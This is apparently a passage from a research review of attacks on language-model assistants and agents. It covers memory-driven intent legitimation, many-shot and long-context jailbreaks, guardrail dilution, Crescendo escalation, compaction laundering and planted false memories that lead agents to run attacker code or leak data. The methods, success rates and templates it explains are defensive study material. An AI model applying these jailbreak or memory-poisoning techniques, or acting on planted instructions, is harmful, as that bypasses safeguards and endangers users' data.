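Memories can also change what a model refuses to do. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure it calls intent legitimation, in which a model infers from a user's background that a harmful request has an innocent purpose. In the paper's example, an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a request it would otherwise refuse as a question about campfires.

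The researchers gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories from ten invented users. The memories contained nothing hostile, and each of the five memory systems tested retrieved three of them per request. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests without memory and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. These figures are averages over eight categories of harm.

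The paper's headline figure is a relative increase of 15.8% to 243.7%. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8% with one memory system, and the largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9% with another. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Context length can affect refusals, so extra text in the context window might weaken them whatever its subject. To test whether the subject of the memories mattered, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles or loneliness. GPT-4o's harmful answers increased mainly in categories related to that theme, while the rate in other categories stayed about the same or fell, which extra text alone would not explain. The researchers also found that retrieved memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of harmful requests closer to that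 of harmless ones.

They then added a reminder that personal information should not justify an unsafe request. With two of the three memory systems they tested, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to about 19.5%, below the 23.1% it had without memory. The reminder seems to have made the model more cautious in general, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original problem came from intent legitimation.

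A user can exploit this failure to get around an assistant's safeguards. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes an attack in which the user first plants innocent-looking memories about a role, hobby or research project, and later makes a harmful request that fits them. The average success rate was 3.9% without memory and about 18% to 25% with it. An outsider who plants a memory in someone else's assistant gains little from making it more permissive, unless they can also get a harmful request to it.

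### What memory does to the people who use it

Software scored the answers in these benchmarks, and nobody had to act on them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered trial by Google DeepMind, measured effects on people. The 992 participants who completed it each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier sessions, a profile based on a questionnaire, or no personal information.

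Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but those whose chatbot had memory felt no closer than the control group. The researchers also tested over-reliance by asking participants to judge the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. It accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

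The groups reported similar levels of self-disclosure, but the number of disclosures the researchers counted in the chat logs rose faster over the five days in the memory group. This result was also exploratory, and the difference in the average count (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. If the result is replicated, memory may lead people to reveal more than they realise, and an attacker who can read the stored memories would find more.

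The trial can't rule out small effects, because the researchers planned it to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Its comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Participants in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, before it had anything to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions for personalising answers, which only the two personalised chatbots had, may explain this.

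Other trials they review also give mixed results. One found that access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Another study found that personalised messages were much more persuasive, while one on political issues found only a small effect.

The trial, which covered five days of relationship advice, provides little evidence that people trust an assistant more because it remembers them, an effect that could help an attacker. None of the participants' chatbots held a planted false memory, so it remains unknown whether participants would have noticed one or followed advice based on it.

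### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI can observe real conversations, so its admission is good evidence that the failure occurs, but the post doesn't include a failure rate.

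The following month, OpenAI said it would start sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In October 2025 it reported that, in its own tests, an updated version of GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

One possible cause is persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character and manner its developer trained or instructed it to keep. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave two chatbots instructions about how to behave and let them talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers' analysis suggests that models' attention to the opening instructions weakens as the conversation gets longer.

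The subject of the conversation also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three open-weight models that separates the usual assistant from other characters a model can play. In simulated conversations, programming tasks kept the models close to the assistant, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Models that moved further were more likely to give harmful answers.

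A few extra turns may make little difference to leakage and sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their tests at the end of conversations with three to five user turns, the rates of both on the last question stayed close to those for single questions. But in a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw their chatbot intensify the emotional content of some ordinary conversations, and they changed its instructions to prevent this.

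A user who wants to weaken a model's safeguards could prolong a conversation and steer it towards subjects that cause drift. An outsider who controls only a document has no such back-and-forth with the model. Drift also may not help the attacker, because the model may become incoherent or harmful in a way unrelated to the attacker's goal.

### Measuring an attack against the baseline

These failures show that memories and long conversations can change a model's behaviour, but an attacker has to change it in a chosen direction. Suppose someone plants a memory that a user prefers a particular investment fund, and the assistant then recommends that fund in 60 of 100 conversations about savings. If it would have recommended the fund in 35 of them without the memory, the attack has increased the rate by 25 percentage points, and reporting 60% success would make the effect look more than twice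 as large as it is.

A second comparison, in which the user had really expressed that preference, would help to identify the cause. If the assistant again recommended the fund 60 times, the model would be treating the planted entry like any other. A defender would then have to verify where the memory came from, or limit how much any stored preference can influence financial advice.

A high baseline failure rate can also hide an attack. Most models already fail nearly all of the sycophancy tests in *PersistBench* with ordinary memories, so replacing one of those memories with a hostile one could hardly raise the failure rate, even if the attacker got the answer they wanted. To detect the attack, researchers would need to compare how often the model gives that answer with and without the planted memory.

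## Experiments on long contexts

A long conversation can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as OpenAI acknowledged. An attacker can also try to do this deliberately, often with a single very long message. Researchers have tested this since 2024, mostly by sending text straight to a model, without the filters and fixed instructions that a finished product would add. They agree that safeguards often weaken as the context grows, but not on the cause. The cause matters to defenders because a filter that looks for harmful examples in the input would help little if harmless text also weakened safeguards.

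### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known long-context attack fills the context window with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues generated the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled hundreds of question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, and ended it with the request they wanted answered. They gave the target model the whole invented dialogue as one input.

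With Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests about subjects such as violence and deception, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the input reached almost 70,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). On yes/no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the harmful answers.

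The researchers found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

*−E[log P(n)] = C·n^(−α) + K*

Here *P(n)* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, and *E* averages over many requests. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a small probability into a large number, so a lower value means a more effective attack. *C* reflects the model's initial resistance, *α* is how quickly further examples reduce it, and *K* is a floor that the value cannot go below, however many examples are added.

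In an invented case with a one-word answer, *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. The typical probability of the harmful answer is about 0.03% after one example, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. If safety training doubles *C* to 16, the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%. If training instead halves *α* to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, and training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, made the model more resistant to short attacks. Neither changed *α*, the rate at which the model learned from added examples, by much, so a long enough attack still worked. They note that this resistance might be sufficient for a model with a limited context window, though combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, which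 made them easier to attack.

Adding a warning before and after the input cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on deception requests from 61% to 2%, whereas adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The researchers did not measure how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

The researchers got these results by querying models through an API. The basic attack doesn't work in ChatGPT or Claude.ai, because their users can't insert invented past turns. But the attack appeared to become more effective when the researchers replaced the usual speaker labels with "Question" and "Answer", which suggests that pasting the examples in as ordinary text might also work.

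### Whether the examples matter

Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without further training. The main evidence is that performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, follows the same kind of power law. If both effects have the same cause, developers may struggle to prevent the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from examples. The subjects of the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not make the model answer requests about deception, but examples from a wide range of other subjects did.

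Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, challenged this account. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Success depended mainly on the length of the input rather than on whether it held 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. In the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did one pair repeated many times. Meaningless placeholder text also worked. The harmless pairs could still have taught a model to answer every question, but the placeholder text contained no questions or answers.

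Most of these tests, however, put the same jailbreak instruction before the added text. They show that long text can help such an instruction succeed, but not that long text alone defeats safeguards. With a harmless instruction in its place, the models mostly resisted until the input was close to its maximum length. With the jailbreak instruction, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum.

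Training may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version before and after its instruction and safety training. Before this training, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones. The training made the harmful examples less effective but the harmless ones more effective.

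### Harmless text about the same subject

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, used no harmful examples. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had a model write harmless educational passages about each request's main keywords. They put the harmful request first in the input and the passages after it. For comparison, they also ran many-shot attacks on the same four models.

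| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | With many-shot examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The percentages are the share of requests each model fulfilled. Compared with the request alone, many-shot examples raised this share for Llama and Gemini, did not raise it for Qwen, and lowered it sharply for Mistral. The harmless text was most effective against Llama and Qwen. For Gemini, the increase is about five of the 80 requests. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates don't describe the assistants in use in late 2026.

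Shah and colleagues conclude that context length itself is a main cause of the loss of safety, but two of their experiments suggest that other factors matter at least as much. Irrelevant web code of the same length had far less effect on Llama than text related to the request. With input length fixed at 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request was at the beginning and much less well when it was at the end. The researchers suggest that related text draws the model's attention away from the request, and that the refusals in safety training mostly come immediately after a request. They did not test either explanation directly.

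They also calculated whether longer attacks are more likely to succeed for the same total number of tokens. An attacker who can process *B* tokens gets *N = B/(P + L)* attempts, where *P* is the number of tokens in the request and *L* is the number of tokens of added harmless text. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − p)^N*. With 10,000 tokens and a 100-token request, the attacker could make 100 attempts without added text or about nine with 1,000 added tokens each, and the nine longer attempts were more likely to produce at least one success. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was about five attempts with 10,000 added tokens each. The calculation leaves out the effort of writing the harmless text, which an attacker can reuse.

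The position effect also appeared in a GPT-4o agent that controls a web browser. Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful goal was at the start of the agent's instructions than when it was at the end. The researchers recommend that developers put the user's request after any long document.

### Requests split into pieces

In all of these attacks, the harmful request appears in full. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to infer the request. They presented each of 100 harmful requests either whole or split into two to four fragments, none of which stated the full aim, and then asked the model neutrally to describe the complete procedure. The researchers gave the fragments on their own or placed them at random points in 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

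The researchers ran every version on 15 models and counted an answer as unsafe only if a judging model found that it fulfilled the harmful aim. When the request was whole, 100% of answers were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 added tokens and 95% with 64,000. When it was split, the figures were 55%, 43% and 42%. Splitting the request therefore lowered the share of safe answers by 45 percentage points with no added text, while adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by 13 points for split requests and 5 points for whole ones.

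Models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash answered every whole request safely without added text but only 55% of them in a context of 64,000 tokens, so a long context alone made it much less safe. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% on whole requests, and its average on split requests fell only from 85% to 78%. Qwen3-next-80b became safer on split requests as the context grew, rising from 44% to 60%. It may not have recognised more of the harm, because an answer also counts as safe when a model fails to put the fragments together.

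To check how often models fail in that way, the researchers also split up harmless requests. The open model GPT-oss-20b correctly reconstructed at least 95% of them at every context length. In contexts of 64,000 tokens, it gave safe answers to only 40% of the harmful requests that required the most inference. The model could evidently assemble fragments in a long text, but it often failed to refuse the harmful requests they formed.

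GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers more often when it reasoned for longer. With split requests in 64,000-token contexts, it answered safely 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. One method of extra safety training raised a small model's safe answers to split requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts in another test from 1.6% to 41%.

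The experiments differ in which possible causes they can tell apart.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Causes it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Number and subject of harmful examples | The effect of subject; more examples also meant a longer input, so number and length remain mixed |
| Kim and colleagues | Content of the added text and number of examples, at equal lengths | Examples from length, mostly with a jailbreak instruction present |
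| Shah and colleagues | Amount, relevance and position of harmless text | Relevance and position from length |
| Fu and colleagues | Whole or split requests, at three lengths | The need to infer the request from length |

All four sets of results come mainly from bare models. Kim and colleagues excluded most commercial models because their built-in filters would have interfered, and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro because they could switch its filter off. Fu and colleagues used each model's default instructions, but did not test a product with a separate guardrail.

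### Guardrails that miss harmful text

Long inputs also cause problems for guardrail models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open guardrail models. They ran two of these in both a strict and a loose mode, giving 15 sets of results. They placed short passages, already labelled safe or unsafe, inside harmless Wikipedia text. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words in total, with 2,200 unsafe inputs at each length. The table shows the share of unsafe inputs that each of six guardrails caught.

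| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86% | 79.95% | 33.45% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.50% | 9.09% | 7.27% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% |

WildGuard caught 1,900 unsafe inputs at the shortest length and two at the longest. Across all 15 sets of results, the share of unsafe inputs caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while accuracy on safe inputs fell by about one point. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict, and the researchers counted these as errors. A product could block any input that receives no readable verdict, but it would then also block many harmless documents.

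A longer input could cause these failures by making the harmful passage a smaller share of the text (dilution) or by giving the guardrail more text to process, regardless of content (absolute length). To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs by repeating the unsafe passage to fill the whole length, which kept the harmful share at 100%. As inputs grew longer, the share of inputs caught fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with repeated passages and from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia text. About a third of the loss therefore remained without dilution.

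That division is approximate, because repetition also makes the harmful passage easier to detect. A guardrail that missed most of a long input might still detect one of several hundred copies, so the test may understate the effect of length. Other evidence also points to dilution. In six guardrails whose internals the researchers examined, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the surrounding text grew. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, hiding everything except that passage raised the share caught from 48% to 70%.

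A simple remedy for dilution is to cut the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one, and flag the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. With piece sizes chosen to suit the input's length, the six guardrails caught all of 320 many-shot attacks, up from an average of 74%. On 960 attacks of the kind Shah and colleagues designed, the average rose from 65% to 81%. But in the main test, false alarms on safe inputs rose from 17% to 29%, since each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it would flag 47% of harmless documents made up of 64 pieces.

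Checking pieces separately also seems poorly suited to catching split requests, because each piece might contain only one fragment. Chen and colleagues didn't test such requests.

An attack on a product may have to get past both the model and its guardrail, and a tactic that works against the model can make the attack easier for the guardrail to detect. Shah's team had the most success against models when the request was at the start of the input, which is also one of the places where guardrails detect harmful text best. Guardrails were also slightly better at detecting harmful text when it was surrounded by related material rather than random articles. Multiplying a model's failure rate by a guardrail's would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often attacks on the product succeed.

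### Gradual escalation

Some attacks build up over a real conversation. In Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024, the user begins with harmless questions and moves step by step towards a harmful one. Because the attack uses real turns rather than the invented dialogue that many-shot jailbreaking needs, anyone with an ordinary chat account can try it, but an outsider who controls only a document cannot.

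Escalation changes several things at once. By the final request, the context is longer, the model has already given some related answers, and persona drift may have set in. The final message may also look harmless on its own, since it can refer to earlier answers without stating the harmful aim. Researchers could separate some of these causes by testing the same final message after an equally long conversation on another subject, and by testing the full request with no prior conversation.

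Shah and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The model refused a harmful task when they asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long series of turns in an agent task. They describe these experiments as initial and give no success rate. The result suggests that a long working history can weaken refusals, but it doesn't measure escalation, because they embedded the harmful request in the history instead of building up to it gradually.

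### What survives compaction

A compaction summary might omit hostile text, or it might keep the text without recording its source. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested this loss of the source on coding agents. In one version of the attack, an agent fixing a bug fetches a malicious troubleshooting page that contains a forged approval. After compaction, the agent may treat the approval as genuine.

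The attack led agents to run the attacker's code in all five agent frameworks that flatten the conversation before summarising it. In live runs of pi, a coding agent used from a terminal, it succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 0% in matching runs without the attack. Unlike most experiments on long inputs, this one used a complete tool that could act on what it read. It also provides direct evidence that hostile text can keep its meaning when a system rewrites it, which had been a necessary assumption in the threat models. A summary within one task is still a simpler case than a long-term memory store, which a system may rewrite many times.

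Neither the length of the conversation nor the forged line's position in it affected whether the line reached the summary. Whether the agent then acted on the line depended on how prominent it was in the summary and how suspicious the attacker's code looked. It also depended on whether the agent had inspected the downloaded files before compaction and whether the summary included its findings.

Compaction can also lose legitimate instructions when nobody is attacking. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction preserves information an agent can read again from disk, but drops some of the rules that appear only in the conversation. Saving the full earlier context to a file did not consistently work better than an ordinary summary. Vaughan (2026), a practitioner's second-hand account, describes three papers from May and June 2026 that also found that compaction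 drops rules. These losses could help an attacker, because a summary might keep a forged approval and omit the user's instruction to ask before running unfamiliar code.

The instructions that developers give the summarising model may contribute to the confusion over sources. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 such prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps as well as a record of events. The summariser may then write its own plan, which the agent can't distinguish from an established fact. The paper proposes checking the summary against its sources and removing unsupported parts before the agent sees it. This check would have to verify who said something as well as whether it appears in the history, because a forged approval on a web page the agent has read also appears there.

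## Laboratory experiments that plant false memories

In the first experiments on planted memories, the attacker could write directly to the memory store. Later experiments gave the attacker less and less access, until the attacker could only publish a web page. Each restriction adds another way for the attack to fail, so success rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

### From the memory store to the web page

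*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add entries to an agent's memory or to the documents it searches. The attack relies on a trigger, a short phrase that has to appear in a later request. An optimisation procedure chooses the phrase so that the embedding model places requests containing it close together and far from ordinary requests. The attacker's entries are in the same region of the vector space, so the search returns them when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. The attack requires no training of the agent's model, and it outperformed four earlier methods on three agents. But someone asking a personal assistant for help with an email would not type the trigger, so the attacker would need some influence over the later request as well as access to the memory or documents.

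*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that doesn't require direct write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves past questions with its own reasoning and reuses them as examples for other users. For example, the attacker might want an agent that looks up medical records to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks about patient A and adds text that leads the agent to reason its way from A to B, then repeats the question with less and less of the added text. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking question followed by false reasoning that the agent wrote itself, and the agent may copy that reasoning when someone else asks about patient A.

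*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that MINJA averaged 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success, so planting a record was evidently easier than using it to change a later answer.

A single planted record strong enough to change an agent's behaviour often looks malicious. *MemIncept*, a later attack that also uses only queries, tries to avoid this problem by planting a set of harmless-looking queries that work together. A filter that checks records one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

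*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to a single interaction. The planted text has two parts: an anchor that makes the memory system retrieve it when a user raises a chosen topic, and a command that steers the answer towards a preset output. *PoisonedRAG* divided its false passages in much the same way. Tian and colleagues report that *InjecMEM* worked across several memory systems and models, survived later changes to the memory, and left other topics unaffected. Pulipaka and colleagues describe it as relying on white-box optimisation, in which the attacker prepares the text with access to a model's internals. The attacker needs less contact with the victim's agent than in MINJA, but more technical resources.

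Some agents save records of tasks they completed successfully and imitate them when a similar task comes up. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of success. The attacker puts them, together with code, in an ordinary-looking file such as a software project's README. When the agent processes the file, it builds a memory store containing the false records, and it later copies their unsafe procedures without needing a trigger. Because the agent builds the poisoned store, the experiment doesn't show whether a memory writer that selects what to save would have accepted the same records.

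In eTAMP (2026), the attacker controls only a web page. An agent reads the page during a task, the record of that task enters its memory, and the planted text affects a later task. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) assumes a similarly limited attacker against agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. The attacker can publish text that the agent might read, but can't query the agent or see its output. The attacker's goal is to make the agent disclose private information in a later session. *MemVenom* (2026) extends memory poisoning to web agents that remember images as well as text.

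*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tests OpenClaw and Hermes in two sessions. After the first session, the researchers check whether the attacker's content is in the memory store. In the second, they ask a related question and check whether the answer reflects that content. The benchmark's "attack success rate" measures only how often the content is stored, so it is an injection rate. One of the attacks contains no instruction. It uses a network administration document that describes re-entering credentials at an outside address as standard procedure, and the agent saves this as policy.

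### The sleeper-memory study

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka et al., May 2026) measures all three stages on the same set of models, for an attacker who controls only a document. The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a document and a memory the attacker wants stored. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court rulings, emails and code.

In 500 pairs the attacker has a behaviour goal, such as making the assistant believe that the user prefers one soft drink or owes $47,000 on credit cards. The other 200 have agent-action goals, which are standing instructions for work with tools. One example tells the agent to upload every finished dataset to an outside address. In each test the assistant received the document, with the attack text in it, and an ordinary question about its contents. Half of the tests began with harmless memories already in the store, which made little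 difference in most settings. (Some experiments, such as *MemoryDojo* (2026), instead let memory build up over a series of tasks.)

The researchers wanted one attack template that would work with any document and any memory. They had Kimi-K2.5 propose templates, tried them on a smaller model, and had Kimi-K2.5 criticise the failures and try again. They narrowed the resulting 30 candidates to ten by testing them on Claude Haiku 4.5, then chose one by testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chosen template imitates the point where a document ends and the user resumes typing, so that the request to save a memory appears to come from the user.

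An attempt counted as successful only if a language model judged that the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning. The table gives the injection rates without added defences. Defences added later lowered these rates by very different amounts from model to model.

| Model | Behaviour, model writes (500) | Action, model writes (200) | Behaviour, separate manager (500) | Action, separate manager (200) |
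|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

(The paper's appendix also gives DeepSeek's first figure as 82.2%, but its count of failed attempts fits 96.2% better.)

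In 500 behaviour tests, which tried to plant false preferences, beliefs and personal details, GPT-5.5 stored the attacker's memory in 499 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 321, or nearly two thirds. The gap was wider in the 200 tests of agent actions, where GPT-5.5 stored the memory in 183 and Claude in 13. Claude's lower rates are more notable because the researchers had used two older Claude models to choose the template.

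Part of the difference comes from the content of the memories. When the researchers directly asked the models to save the agent-action goals used in later tests, GPT-5.5 agreed in 95.5% of cases and Claude in 56.5%. Claude therefore objects to many of these instructions regardless of their source, and it has less reason to object to a false preference for a brand.

The models also differed in how they failed to store memories. Pulipaka and colleagues examined the attempts that left nothing in memory, pooling those that used the main template with those that used an older attack. Claude openly refused in 42% of the behaviour cases and 61% of the agent-action cases, often warning the user about the hidden text. GPT-5.5 almost always answered the question without mentioning the hidden text. When Claude complied, it typically began its reply by saying that it had saved a memory. Claude's refusals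 and its announcements of saved memories would both give a user a chance to notice the attack, but the study had no human users.

### How much depends on the wording

The older attack hides the memory in a fake user review. In behaviour tests of this attack, DeepSeek stored the memory 79% of the time, GPT-5.5 4.2% of the time, and Claude never. From these results, GPT-5.5 would have looked almost as safe as Claude before the researchers found the new template. A low storage rate against one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist the next.

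The researchers also tested 20 versions of the attack text, each on 30 samples, with Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Formatting made little difference, but phrasing mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 stored the memory in 97.5% of tests when the text contained an explicit request to save something, 72.5% when the request was casual and conversational, and 8.3% when the text only mentioned the fact in passing. Kimi showed the same pattern.

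These attacks therefore work mainly because the model mistakes the attacker's request for the user's. They are weaker evidence that an assistant will pick up a false fact nobody asked it to remember, as in the scenarios with Forcepoint's travel page and the network document above. The document's language made little difference. On 200 documents in 20 languages other than English, with the attack text still in English, GPT-5.5 stored 99.5% of the memories and Claude stored 66%.

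### The software around the model

In this study, the separate manager saw the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document. The attacker's claim could reach the manager only if the assistant repeated it, so the researchers used a different template, designed to make the assistant acknowledge the claim in its reply. This extra step helps explain why most rates are lower in the right-hand columns.

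How often the attacker's memory is stored also depends on the manager. The researchers gave five managers the same conversations, which were based on 70 documents and six assistants. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's memory in 24% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, did so in 64%. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so other managers would probably have stored fewer hostile memories.

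For the tests in which the assistant wrote its own memories, the researchers tried to reproduce the conditions of each company's product. They reconstructed the system prompts mainly from leaked copies. To learn how each product presents uploaded files to the assistant, they uploaded some and asked the assistant what it had received. They then ran GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini in one another's settings, with 50 behaviour goals and 50 agent-action goals in each combination.

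| Model (behaviour / action) | GPT-style setting | Claude-style setting | Gemini-style setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% / 94% | 4% / 2% | 2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% / 56% | 66% / 6% | 18% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% / 100% | 68% / 24% | 86% / 74% |

GPT-5.5's injection rate falls from 99.8% to almost zero in the other companies' settings, so the rate depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Claude's low rates also depend partly on its setting, since it stored nearly all the behaviour memories in the GPT-style setting. But it stored fewer agent-action memories there than the other two models did, which suggests that some of its resistance comes from the model.

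Each swap changed the system prompt, the memory tool, the position of existing memories and the document format at once, so it is unclear from the results which matters most. Document format is a plausible candidate. The GPT-style setting presents an uploaded document as plain text with no boundary, while the other two wrap it in labels. Without labels, a model may more easily mistake a fake user request in the document for a real one.

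### What happened in later conversations

For the later stages, the researchers selected 400 of the attacker's goals, half of each kind, and tested each in a new conversation without the original document. They worded each memory as the model had when asked to save it, or used another model's wording if it had refused. The later stages therefore include memories that some models would probably never have stored.

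Half of the new conversations were about the same subject as the planted memory, and half were unrelated. A language model that was given the attacker's goal wrote the related ones, and a second model rejected any that revealed the goal. The related conversations therefore probably match the planted memory more closely than most real conversations would.

Retrieval depended mainly on whether the conversation or task was related to the planted memory. A model that selected relevant memories returned the planted one in 90% to 95% of related behaviour conversations and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Results were similar for agent actions, but retrieval in unrelated tasks was higher, at 13% to 18%.

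Similarity search is less selective because it always returns a fixed number of memories. In stores of 40 to 60 memories, a search that returned 15 retrieved the planted behaviour memory in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations, while one that returned five did so in 3% to 6%. For agent actions, even a search that returned five still retrieved at least 98% of the planted memories in unrelated tasks, probably because general instructions about finishing and sending work resemble almost any request to an agent.

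The usage rates in the next table assume that the memory is already in the context window, and each rests on 100 tests.

| Model | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
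| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

The paper's headline finding, that planted memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, comes from the related-action column. The preprint's abstract correctly describes this as a share of successful retrievals. But Pulipaka and colleagues' abstract for ICML, another machine-learning conference, wrongly calls it a share of successful injections, and the preprint's introduction wrongly presents it as a retrieval rate.

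When the model controlled its own memory, instructions to leak data were always the hardest or second hardest to plant among five categories of agent action. Once these instructions were in memory, however, every model carried them out more often than those in any other category. Claude, for example, performed or attempted 44% of data leaks, compared with 33% of agent actions overall. This may be because a request to upload files looks suspicious in a stranger's document but routine in a list of the user's preferences.

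For behaviour goals, a judging model rated the planted memory's influence on each conversation from 1 (none detectable) to 4, and the usage rate is the share of conversations rated above 1. With GPT-5.5, 54 of the 100 related conversations scored above 1, and 37 scored 3 or 4, which indicates strong influence. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. The usage rate is not adjusted for a baseline from the same conversations without the planted memory.

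### From three rates to one

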